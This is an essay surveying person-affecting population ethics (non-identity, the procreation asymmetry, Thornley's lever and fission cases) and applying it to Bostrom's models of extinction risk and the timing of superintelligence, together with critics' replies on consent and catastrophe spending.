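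Wasserman has also proposed judging parents by their reasons. A parent who never considers the hardships her child may face wrongs the child, but one who weighs them with proper concern and goes ahead does not. So choosing to have the less happy of two possible children need not be wrong. Tim Mulgan's proposal is stranger. He asks which moral code would do the most good if most people absorbed it, and thinks it would include two mistaken beliefs: that the same people will exist whatever we do, and that a choice cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody. These mistakes come naturally to us and cancel out, so people who make both will reject Depletion. The code may be worth teaching, but Mulgan recommends it for the total welfare it produces, which is an impersonal reason.

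### Existence as a benefit, or no wrong at all

In a paper published in 2017, Parfit counted existing as a benefit to the person who exists. He suggested that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. If the 14-year-old waits, her later child receives a greater benefit than her first son would have, so waiting is better in both ways.

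The two parts of the principle conflict when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Two trillion people at level 1 receive twice the total benefit of ten billion at level 100, but each receives a hundredth as much. Parfit did not say how to weigh total benefit against benefit per person, and called the principle only one of our beliefs. If Bobby would benefit from existing, it is also harder to see why we need not create him.

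David Heyd and David Boonin accept the conclusion that most people find incredible. In 1992, Heyd held that we cannot compare a person's existence with her non-existence, so creating a child cannot wrong the child, even if its life is miserable. He thought such a choice fell outside ordinary ethics, so he did not call it permissible either. In 2014, Boonin limited the claim to lives worth living. He said we resist the conclusion because when people are badly off, someone has usually made them worse off, and we carry the usual judgement over to a case where nobody has. This may explain a first reaction, but it is a less convincing explanation of why philosophers who have had the distinction in mind for forty years still think Depletion wrong.

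### Wilma and the parent trap

These replies mostly concern who will exist. A complete person-affecting theory must also cover choices about how many people will exist, and should explain the procreation asymmetry.

One attempt counts only actual people. On this view, as on Narveson's, whether it is wrong to have a miserable child depends on whether we have the child. Hare avoided this by judging each act by its effects on the people who would exist if we did it.

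Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) show in *The Parent Trap* that Hare's theory can nonetheless require someone to have a child. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make her child, Pebbles, miserable. She would still like to have a child, and there is a cure, but it would require a great sacrifice from her.

| Wilma's choice | Wilma's level | Pebbles's level |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | no life |
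| Child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Child after the cure | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma has no child, she is the only person who counts, and she would have been better off with a miserable child, so remaining childless is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both count, and their total of 11 is less than the 12 they would have had with it, so that is wrong too. She must therefore take the cure and have Pebbles, at a loss of 8 to herself. Campbell and Kaczmarek find the same problem in other theories on which an act's permissibility depends on whether we do it. They construct two new versions that avoid it, but these sometimes permit creating miserable people. It is hard to see how an option that Wilma must not take could oblige her to have a child.

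### Meacham's matching

Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, derives the asymmetry from the rule that we should do the least harm. The harm an option does to a person is the gap between her welfare in that option and the highest welfare she has in any available option. In finding that highest level, we count her welfare as zero in any option where she does not exist. A person at −5 therefore suffers 5 units of harm if we could have chosen not to create her. A happy person whom we never create suffers none, because we add up harm only to people who exist in the option we choose.

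Meacham deals with non-identity by pairing people across outcomes. His rule pairs people who already exist with themselves, then pairs as many others as possible in whatever way minimises harm. The 14-year-old's son is paired with the child she would have had later, so having him now does harm and she ought to wait. The rule also blocks the repugnant conclusion. In a choice between ten people at level 100 and any number at level 1, it pairs ten of the second group with the first ten. Each of them is 99 below their counterpart, so choosing the larger population does 990 units of harm.

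Meacham applies the rule to a small version of the mere addition paradox.

| Outcome | First ten people | Second ten people |
|---|---|---|
| A | level 10 | do not exist |
| A+ | level 10 | level 5 |
| B | level 9 | level 9 |

If only A and A+ are available, neither does any harm and we may choose either. If only A+ and B are available, we must choose B, because it does 10 units of harm and A+ does 40. If only A and B are available, we must choose A. Most people find these verdicts natural. When all three options are available, we must choose A because it does no harm, although A+ was just as acceptable when B was unavailable. Meacham proves that anyone who accepts the verdicts about the pairs, and thinks that every choice includes at least one permissible option, must let the comparison between two options depend on which others are available.

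That proof is probably the best defence of menu-dependence, which also lets Meacham's view escape the impossibility theorems, since they assume a fixed ranking of outcomes. The pairing is harder to defend because it treats a stranger's better life as a better life for me. Meacham concedes that one might call the result only "person-affecting-ish".

His rule also has an awkward implication for twins. Suppose that we can create nobody, twins at levels 5 and 10, or twins at levels 6 and 9. The least harmful way to match the twins across the last two options pairs 5 with 6 and 10 with 9, so either option leaves one twin a unit below the highest level available to that twin. Creating nobody does no harm, so the rule requires it. Meacham discusses a case with these numbers and suggests that our discomfort comes from overlooking which options are available. But Thornley points out that people early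 in a pregnancy with twins face roughly this choice, since any way of dividing their attention will leave at least one child less well off than possible. A theory that forbids having happy twins for this reason no longer fits the intuition behind the asymmetry.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, blames the difficulty on the idea that well-being is something to promote. In his view, our reasons to make people well off are conditional on their existence. Narveson's comparison with promises helps to explain this. We have a reason to ensure that if we make a promise, we keep it, and we can comply by keeping the promise or by not making one. Likewise, we have a reason to ensure that if someone exists, her life goes well. Creating a miserable person violates this condition, but creating a happy person or creating nobody satisfies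 it.

For the choice between Amy and Bobby, Frick adds a selection requirement. When we choose between creating two possible people, we have a reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the standard that will apply once that person exists. This lets him say that we may create nobody, but that if we create someone, it should be Bobby.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but criticise it. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies with other kinds of reason fail, and that Frick cannot infer "we have no reason to create happy people" from "we act for people's sake". *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions under the label "state-regarding reasons". The comparison with promises shows that a set of reasons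 can have the asymmetrical structure he wants, but it doesn't settle whether reasons to benefit people have that structure, which Sidgwick and Narveson already disagreed about.

### Pummer: happiness as permission

Theron Pummer, who argues against the asymmetry in *Adding Happy People*, elsewhere builds a theory that keeps it. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that require from reasons that only permit. If you can save a stranger only by losing your legs, the stranger's life gives you a reason that requires you to help, and the loss of your legs gives you a reason that permits you not to. (*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* draws a similar line between "requiring" and "justifying" reasons.)

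Pummer holds that the suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Without that permitting reason, any suffering would make it wrong to have a child, however happy the child would be. He adds that if we create someone, we have a requiring reason to give that same person more happiness rather than less.

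Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. On Pummer's view, Amy's suffering counts against creating her. Her happiness is enough to permit creating her rather than nobody, but not rather than Bobby, whose life would contain just as much happiness. So we may create Bobby or nobody, but not Amy. Pummer gets this result without pairing Amy with anyone, since the objection is to suffering that she herself would undergo.

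If neither life contains any suffering, and Amy would have 40 happy years to Bobby's 60, the theory permits creating Amy. Pummer thinks we should distrust the contrary intuition, because it is hard to imagine a life without even boredom. He finds the intuition more trustworthy when each would suffer for six months and only their happiness differs. To accommodate it, he adds a principle that a justification can weaken or silence the reason that suffering gives. This addition matters a great deal in Lesser Depletion, because what the later people lack compared with the people under Conservation may well be mostly happiness.

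Pummer also rejects Frick's selection requirement as it applies to lives without suffering. If we create Amy, she could not have been better off and Bobby never exists, so neither has a complaint against our creating her. A requirement to prefer Bobby must therefore rest on something besides the points of view of particular people.

Comparing complaints pair by pair creates a further difficulty, which Parfit raised in the 1980s.

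| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | no life |
| B | no life | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | no life | 100 |

Amy's loss counts against C when A is available, Bobby's against A when B is available, and Carley's against B when C is available. Each option loses to another, so all three seem wrong. Pummer mentions several repairs, such as permitting whichever option loses by the least, but does not choose among them. Meacham's rule avoids the problem because the three options do equal harm.

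### Thornley's dilemma: Amy, Bobby or both

Philosophers can keep adjusting theories like these to escape particular counterexamples. Thornley therefore tries to refute every view on which we may create happy people but need not. The narrow versions of this view permit creating Amy at wellbeing level 1 instead of Bobby at level 100. Thornley asks what they imply if we could also create both.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
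|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | no life |
| Bobby alone | no life | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a theory still permits creating Amy alone, even though creating both would be better for her, add only another good life, and leave the two of them equal. Thornley calls this implication "Permissible to Choose Dominated Options" and says Joe Horton's theory has it. Creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100, only in the sense in which I harm a stranger by giving him £10 when I could have given him £11. If a defender appeals to this harm, it is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone.

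Suppose instead that creating both is permissible. Compared with creating Bobby alone, this lowers his welfare from 100 to 10 and adds only a mediocre life for Amy. Thornley calls this "Permissible to Do Serious Harm for Mediocre Creation" and attributes it to Abelard Podgorski's theory. Even the total view forbids it, since 20 is less than 100. The natural defence is that Bobby's existence is still up to us, so he has no claim to the better life. Heyd said something close to this about all possible people. The defence implies that parents who could give a child an excellent life without any sacrifice may give the same child a poor one, provided they could also have had no child, and very few people will accept that.

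The remaining possibility is that creating Bobby alone is the only permissible option. Creating Amy alone was permissible before, but it has become wrong because we can now create both, even though creating both is also wrong. Thornley calls this "Losers Can Dislodge Winners". He compares it to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, heard that there was also cherry, and said, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry."

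A rule of least harm that does not pair different people has this problem. Creating Amy alone does 9 units of harm, creating both does 90, and creating Bobby alone does none. Pummer's theory seems to have the same problem when nobody would suffer. Meacham's pairing avoids it here because his view forbids creating Amy alone from the start. It does not avoid it in the case of the twins, where each way of creating them is permissible if the only alternative is to create nobody, but becomes wrong if the other way is also available.

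I think a defender of narrow views should accept this third drawback. Thornley grants that person-affecting views already let the menu of options matter in milder ways, and Meacham's proof shows that some menu-dependence is hard to avoid. The defender can also explain why the menu matters here. If we could have given Amy 10, she can complain about getting 1, but if we create Bobby alone, nobody has a complaint. Thornley replies that creating Bobby does nothing for Amy. The explanation is also weak because we could have given Amy 10 only by wronging Bobby, and we do not usually owe people an apology for failing to benefit them at someone else's expense.

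### Two levers

Wide views forbid creating Amy in place of Bobby, so Thornley needs a different case for them. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at level 1. Pulling the right lever prevents Bobby, who will otherwise exist at level 100. If the levers are tied together, we can either pull both and get Amy or leave both and get Bobby. A wide view implies that pulling them is wrong. If the levers are untied, we decide about Amy first, cannot change that decision, and then decide about Bobby.

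Suppose that pulling both levers is still wrong when we pull them one after the other, and that creating Amy is not wrong in itself. Then preventing Bobby's existence must be wrong once we have created Amy. If our earlier choice doesn't affect whether preventing his existence is wrong, it is wrong even if we never created Amy. But that amounts to a duty to create a happy person, which person-affecting views deny. Defenders of wide views must therefore give up one of these assumptions, and Thornley argues that giving up any of them has serious drawbacks.

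They could say that pulling both levers is wrong only if someone has tied them together ("Wrongness Depends on Lever-Lashing"). But it makes no difference to Amy or Bobby whether we act in one step or two. This answer also no longer supports the verdict that a mother should have a better-off child later instead of a worse-off child now, since she could usually have both.

They could say that it is wrong to create Amy when we may later decline to create Bobby ("Pulling the First Lever is Wrong"). This is especially hard to believe if Amy's level would be 99. It would also forbid people from having children until they could give those children the best lives they would ever be able to give.

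Or they could say that preventing Bobby is wrong only if we have already created Amy ("Wrongness Depends on First Lever"). If a friend asked whether she ought to have a child, we would then need to know about her earlier decisions. She might have to have this child if she once had a less happy one, and she might be forbidden to have it, however wonderful its life would be, if she once declined to have a happier one.

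Thornley assigns these drawbacks to particular narrow theories but not to particular wide ones, though we can work some of them out. When we reach the second lever, Amy already exists, so Meacham's rule pairs her only with herself and permits us to prevent Bobby. His view must therefore either permit pulling both levers in turn or forbid pulling the first, depending on what we would do about Bobby if we did not create Amy. Frick's selection requirement does not apply at the second lever, because we are no longer choosing between two possible people. Thornley makes similar points about Woodward's rights, Shiffrin's harms and Hare's concern for "your child". All three explain what is wrong with creating Amy in terms of Amy, whose life is already settled by the second lever.

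Past choices affect what we owe in other parts of ethics. For example, someone may have to meet a friend only because they promised to. A defender of wide views could say that creating Amy commits us in a similar way. The comparison is weak because a promise gives someone a claim, whereas creating Amy gives neither her nor Bobby a claim to Bobby's existence. The defender could also reply that pulling both levers can be wrong as a plan even if neither pull is wrong. Thornley seems to assume otherwise. But the defender would then have to explain how someone who pulls the levers in turn has done wrong without doing anything wrong at any moment.

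The case may matter less for policy than for families. A government choosing between Depletion and Conservation is like someone whose levers are tied, because one decision settles both who will exist and who won't. Defenders of a wide view can therefore condemn Depletion without settling what to say when the levers are untied, but they still have to explain why the number of steps should matter.

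### Splitting Anna

Thornley's second argument is based on Parfit's thought experiments about fission, in which one person divides into two. Surgeons could separate the halves of Anna's brain and put each into an exact copy of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would flow into each of theirs. The figures give the welfare of Anna's life before the split and of the lives that follow.

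| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | no life | no life |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Person-affecting views give less weight to the good lives of extra people, so applying them requires deciding whether Lefty and Righty are extra. If both are, No Split looks better than Split A, because Anna has 80 rather than 70. Yet Split A seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would go on to a wonderful life, and it is hard to see how Righty's doing equally well could turn this into a loss. Counting only one of them as extra would be arbitrary, since their starting points are the same.

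Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each seems to give the wrong answer. It makes Split C worth 70, less than No Split. But Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, because with Lefty alone she would have 10 followed by 90, and Righty's life is good too. Split C seems better than Split B, because it has more welfare and shares it equally. So Split C seems better for Anna than No Split.

If neither Lefty nor Righty is extra, their welfare counts in full, and person-affecting views lead to their own repugnant conclusion. Someone who would have a life at level 80 could instead split at the start into a hundred people, each at level 1. If we add up their welfare, the total is 100, so we ought to split her. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views either stop being about what is good for particular people or face versions of the problems that made the total view unattractive.

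A commenter on Thornley's forum post about the paper suggested counting only the best-off person after a split. No Split is then worth 80, Split B 100 and Split C 70, so we should choose Split B. This avoids the hundred barely worthwhile lives, but in Split C it counts Lefty's 60 in full and Righty's 60 as nothing.

The same reader made a better point, that splitting someone into many poor lives need not be worse for anyone. It resembles giving one person an enormously long life that is barely worth living at each moment. If that seems a bad exchange for a short and wonderful life, the problem is with adding up welfare within a life, which impersonal views also face. Thornley answers that each of the hundred is continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life, which makes the result worse than creating a hundred strangers. People who hold person-affecting views because they object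 to sacrificing anyone for strangers may not be moved by the fission case, since it involves no strangers. The levers and the choice between Amy, Bobby and both challenge their view more seriously.

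## From 2003: extinction risk judged for all possible people and for the living alone

The last section tested theories mostly on hypothetical cases. Bostrom has applied the same ethical division to the practical question of how fast humanity should develop powerful technology. His 2003 paper, which mainly counts everyone who might ever live, makes very different recommendations from his 2026 paper, which counts only people who are already alive.

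### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom starts from the fact that stars are burning up energy that could support people. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours, has about ten trillion stars and that an average star could support ten billion people. The supercluster could then support 100 billion trillion people at once. If a life lasts a century, or about three billion seconds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom claims only that the loss is more than ten trillion.

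If people could live as computer simulations, his estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

On the total view, each of these missing lives is a loss, provided it would have been worth living. Bostrom says this condition assumes little, because people commonly think that most lives are worth living even now. He adds that someone who values relationships, character or beauty can reach the same conclusion, as long as the value grows with the number of lives and does not depend on when they are lived.

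Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, even though settling the supercluster one second sooner would add more lives than almost any charity could save.

### One percentage point of risk against ten million years

Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, since galaxies last for billions of years. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years at a steady size. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, which roughly balances the gain from raising our chance of getting that future by one percentage point, since this would add at least 1 per cent to its expected value. The lower our chance of survival,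 the longer the delay we should accept. If that chance is 50 per cent, one more percentage point is worth nearly 20 million years on the same assumptions.

We could not realistically cause a delay nearly that long. Bostrom therefore concludes that, for a standard utilitarian, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" reduces in practice to "Minimize existential risk!"

The argument depends heavily on Sidgwick's principle that the time at which something happens doesn't affect its value. At a pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, Arrow's tentative figure, a one-year delay lowers the value of everything after it by 1 per cent. A reduction of one percentage point in extinction risk would then be worth about one year of delay rather than ten million.

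### The same question for people already alive

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Bostrom asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He compares this loss to poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important, but it would not override everything else.

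Bostrom then adds that some people alive today might survive to enjoy the settled future, if medicine learns to halt ageing in time. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. If they could live for billions of years with much greater mental powers, even a small chance of doing so might be worth an astronomical amount to them. Its value depends on whether extra years and resources would keep making them better off, and he notes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.

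A person-affecting utilitarian wants humanity to survive and the people who now exist to live long enough to benefit. A total utilitarian who must choose between speed and safety should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people will die of old age against the risk that everyone will die in a catastrophe.

In a footnote, Bostrom gives non-identity as his reason for leaving out people who have not been conceived. Defenders of wide views would object, and so would anyone who holds the procreation asymmetry, since miserable future lives count on that view. This matters if a new technology could go wrong and leave people alive but suffering.

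### 40 years against 1,400

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* develops this trade-off for one technology, superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he suggests that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He answers the warning that everyone will die if anyone builds it by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true.

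His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Calling the probability of failure *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

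(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk of universal death, for example, people could expect 140 more years on average, although they would probably get none.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Bostrom thinks his figure of 1,400 years is conservative because it assumes no progress against accidents or infections. But the argument also requires a cure for ageing to reach everyone, and some readers objected that it might go only to the rich or powerful.

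### How long to wait for safety

Since safety research might reduce the risk, Bostrom next models when to launch. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year until launch, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life, and that the risk of failure falls by a fixed proportion each year.

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone falls by a tenth each year and has reached 19 per cent. Over the next year 2.5 per cent of people will die, and about four-fifths of them would have gained a long life from a launch today. Waiting a year would therefore deprive about 2 per cent of the population of that gain. It would also lower the risk of killing everyone by a tenth of 19 per cent, or about 2 percentage points. The gains and losses balance, so this is the best time to launch for people now alive, who would lose more than they gained from any further delay.

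Bostrom's formula gives the following results for a risk that starts at 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | up to 97% | none |
| 1% | up to 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The waits in the table are short when safety improves either very slowly or very fast, because in the first case waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and in the second the safety work is soon finished.

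In the third row, launching at a 32 per cent risk gives people now alive an average of 774 more years. Waiting until the risk fell to 1 per cent would take 76 years. By then about 85 per cent of them would be dead, and the average would be 240 years. On the reasoning of the 2003 paper, however, cutting the risk of extinction by 31 percentage points is worth a delay of about 300 million years.

Someone who counts all possible people need not wait for perfect safety, though, because other dangers could end humanity during the delay. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. He worried that even greater risks could be rational for selfish actors. To see why, we can replace a person's yearly chance of dying in the model with humanity's yearly chance of dying out. If humanity's chance is,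 for illustration, 0.1 per cent and a successful launch would end the danger, humanity should launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 per cent. If that risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 years if only the living count. The dates differ mainly because a person's yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's chance of dying out.

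### Discounting, risk aversion and the worst off

People may care less about the later centuries of a very long life. Bostrom models this with a pure discount rate of 3 per cent a year, at which 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years now, and 40 are worth 18. He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. Finally, he allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their lives and dying immediately. The table applies his formulas to the first choice, between launching now and never launching.

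| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% |
| With discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | 72% |
| With discounting, life twice as good, and moderate risk aversion | 61% |

The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption, which Sidgwick would have shared, that a year in the 28th century is worth as much to someone as next year. But even the lowest figure in the table is far higher than most people would accept for a new technology.

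Discounting usually makes it better to wait longer, because it reduces the value of the distant years that a launch might bring. But if life afterwards would be good enough, discounting makes it better to launch sooner, because impatient people want the improvement soon. On the assumptions in the last row, Bostrom recommends waiting 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. If life afterwards would be ten times as good, and people are not averse to risk, he recommends waiting 4.1 years. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, he recommends launching immediately on both sets of assumptions.

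Many philosophers think that benefits to the worst off should count for more. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them have little time to wait. The conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. If a life is complete at about 70, the old have already had their share and the young could miss theirs, so we should wait considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that we undervalue extra years by picturing them as years of illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

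In his later models, safety research can speed up once a very capable system exists and researchers can study it directly. The best course in these models is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways an attempted pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful countries or by becoming permanent.

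### What Bostrom does and doesn't conclude

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, and the paper was still at version 1.0 in August 2026. He also set aside questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He wrote that the paper's analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

When readers of an online copy objected to the focus on existing people, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this focus was correct or endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one component of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament", in which rival ethical theories share influence over a decision. Read that way, the paper helps to work out what one of those theories would recommend. But much of its language is unconditional. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy, which is true only if we leave out people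 who don't yet exist.

One reader asked whether launch would ever happen, since each year there is a new group of living people whose interests might justify a new delay. In the basic model, at least, the delays don't go on forever, because the risk has fallen by the time the new group decides. If the best wait was nine years, a year later it is eight.

A more serious objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If each of a hundred generations had accepted a 5 per cent risk of extinction for a chance of much longer life, and none had gained it, humanity would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving. A presentist must say that each gamble was reasonable if the odds were good enough for the people taking it, even though almost nobody after them would have lived.

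### Killing 97 per cent to save 3 per cent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction in his model could equally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader used this to construct a second offer, in which a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. In the first model, this is exactly as good as the original gamble, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets the 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second offer monstrous. Yet if we care at all about people after us, it is better than the original gamble, because its roughly 240 million survivors can have children. So it seems that we should reject the original gamble as well.

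Bostrom replied that his first model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. Egalitarians may object that a lottery, though it could equalise everyone's chances beforehand, would still leave some people dead and others with a thousand years of life.

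The first reply is fair, but the same comparison applies to his more elaborate models at whatever risk they accept. In the example with a 32 per cent risk, the equivalent offer is certain to kill about 2.6 billion people. The second reply is stronger, because many people think that fairness and the difference between killing and allowing deaths matter morally. But it also undermines using average life expectancy to judge a launch, because if fairness can rule out the lottery even when the average is favourable, lack of consent might rule out the launch.

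An equivalence theorist has little reason to prefer the second offer merely because it leaves survivors, whereas Parfit thinks those survivors could preserve most of what is at stake.

### Häggström on consent

In his response, *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He calls the passage where Bostrom restricts the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause". Bostrom can tell critics that his conclusions merely follow from one perspective, while policymakers take them as a case for haste. Häggström thinks authors are responsible for which perspective they publish first, especially if superintelligence might destroy us before the second paper appears.

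When another reader predicted that people would misuse the paper in this way, Bostrom called it plausible. He also defended exploring the consequences of a position that philosophers take seriously, whether or not he accepts it. That is a good reason to write the paper, but a weaker reason to write it without a prominent estimate of how much the conclusions would change if future people counted even slightly.

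Häggström also says that the paper disregards consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to risk surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes a risk on eight billion people. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

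Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that although the patient makes the final decision, somebody can still work out the trade-offs to help her. The same calculation can inform voters, governments or whoever else ought to decide. This is right, but it makes the calculation only one input to the decision. If most people understood the odds and still refused, a favourable average would not entitle anyone to overrule them.

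### What living people want for their children and the world

The models measure how long and how well living people live. Most people also want things this measure leaves out, such as good lives for their children and a world that carries on. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

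This covers only relatives who are already alive. The hope that there will be later generations has no obvious opposite, because loving a parent gives nobody a reason to want humanity to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such hopes, but said that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. That seems too quick, because the wish belongs to someone who exists now, and if getting what we want is part of our welfare, then losing the future harms us.

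Even modest concern for the future changes the result. One reader modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example with a 32 per cent risk, their life expectancy would fall from 774 years to 696. They could then wait about 22 years before launch instead of about 9, by which time the risk would have halved to 16 per cent.

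It is hard to say how much people would give up for future generations. Readers who doubted that people care much pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change. Others pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Neither settles the question. For example, someone can have no children and still be appalled at the thought that nobody will have any.

Living people may also gain extra years in other ways. If anti-ageing drugs arrived without superintelligence, living people would lose less by waiting to launch it. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years to launch, because most people alive now would still be alive then.

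### The same premise used to argue for caution

Two other calculations start from the interests of the living and conclude that we should do much more to prevent catastrophes. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) responds to people who assumed that extinction matters only on the total view. It calculates that extinction would deprive the 7.6 billion people alive of an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total, without counting any future person.

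He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01 per cent a year. Following an earlier estimate, he also assumed that spending a billion dollars a year would reduce this risk by a hundredth. Allowing for uncertainty in these figures, he estimated that the spending would save about 330,000 expected years of life annually, at an average cost of $9,200 per year of life (range $1,500 to $26,000).

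That is much more expensive than the best global health programmes, but it compares well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries. Lewis concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is a good use of money for someone with a person-affecting view, though probably not the best. He described the model as a rough first attempt with innumerable limitations. In particular, one could easily dispute how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk.

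In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the methods the American government already uses to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. Thornley argues against person-affecting views elsewhere, but the conclusion here doesn't depend on rejecting them. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From published estimates, they derive a 17 per cent risk of one this century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. That gives an average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

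They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including AI safety research, better vaccines and protective equipment, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. They think these measures would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
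2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the range used by the US Department of Transportation, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans alive today, so their share is worth $517 billion.

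Even the last figure exceeds the cost. On assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the total benefits are over 20 times the cost. However, their argument depends on a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they have not measured. If the measures reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans alone would be less than the $400 billion cost on the cautious assumptions.

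They recommend this approach even to people who think that the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. A government that acted on that belief would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not support it for long. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify funding most of the best measures, and further spending would achieve less and less. Suppose that a pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and then a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. Halving either chance cuts the overall risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

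Some measures, such as a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, protect humanity but do little for the people who pay for them. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund such measures to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American paid $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion annually. This is one way to count citizens' wishes for the future, which Bostrom's models leave out, without giving unborn people any weight of their own.

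### Why the conclusions differ

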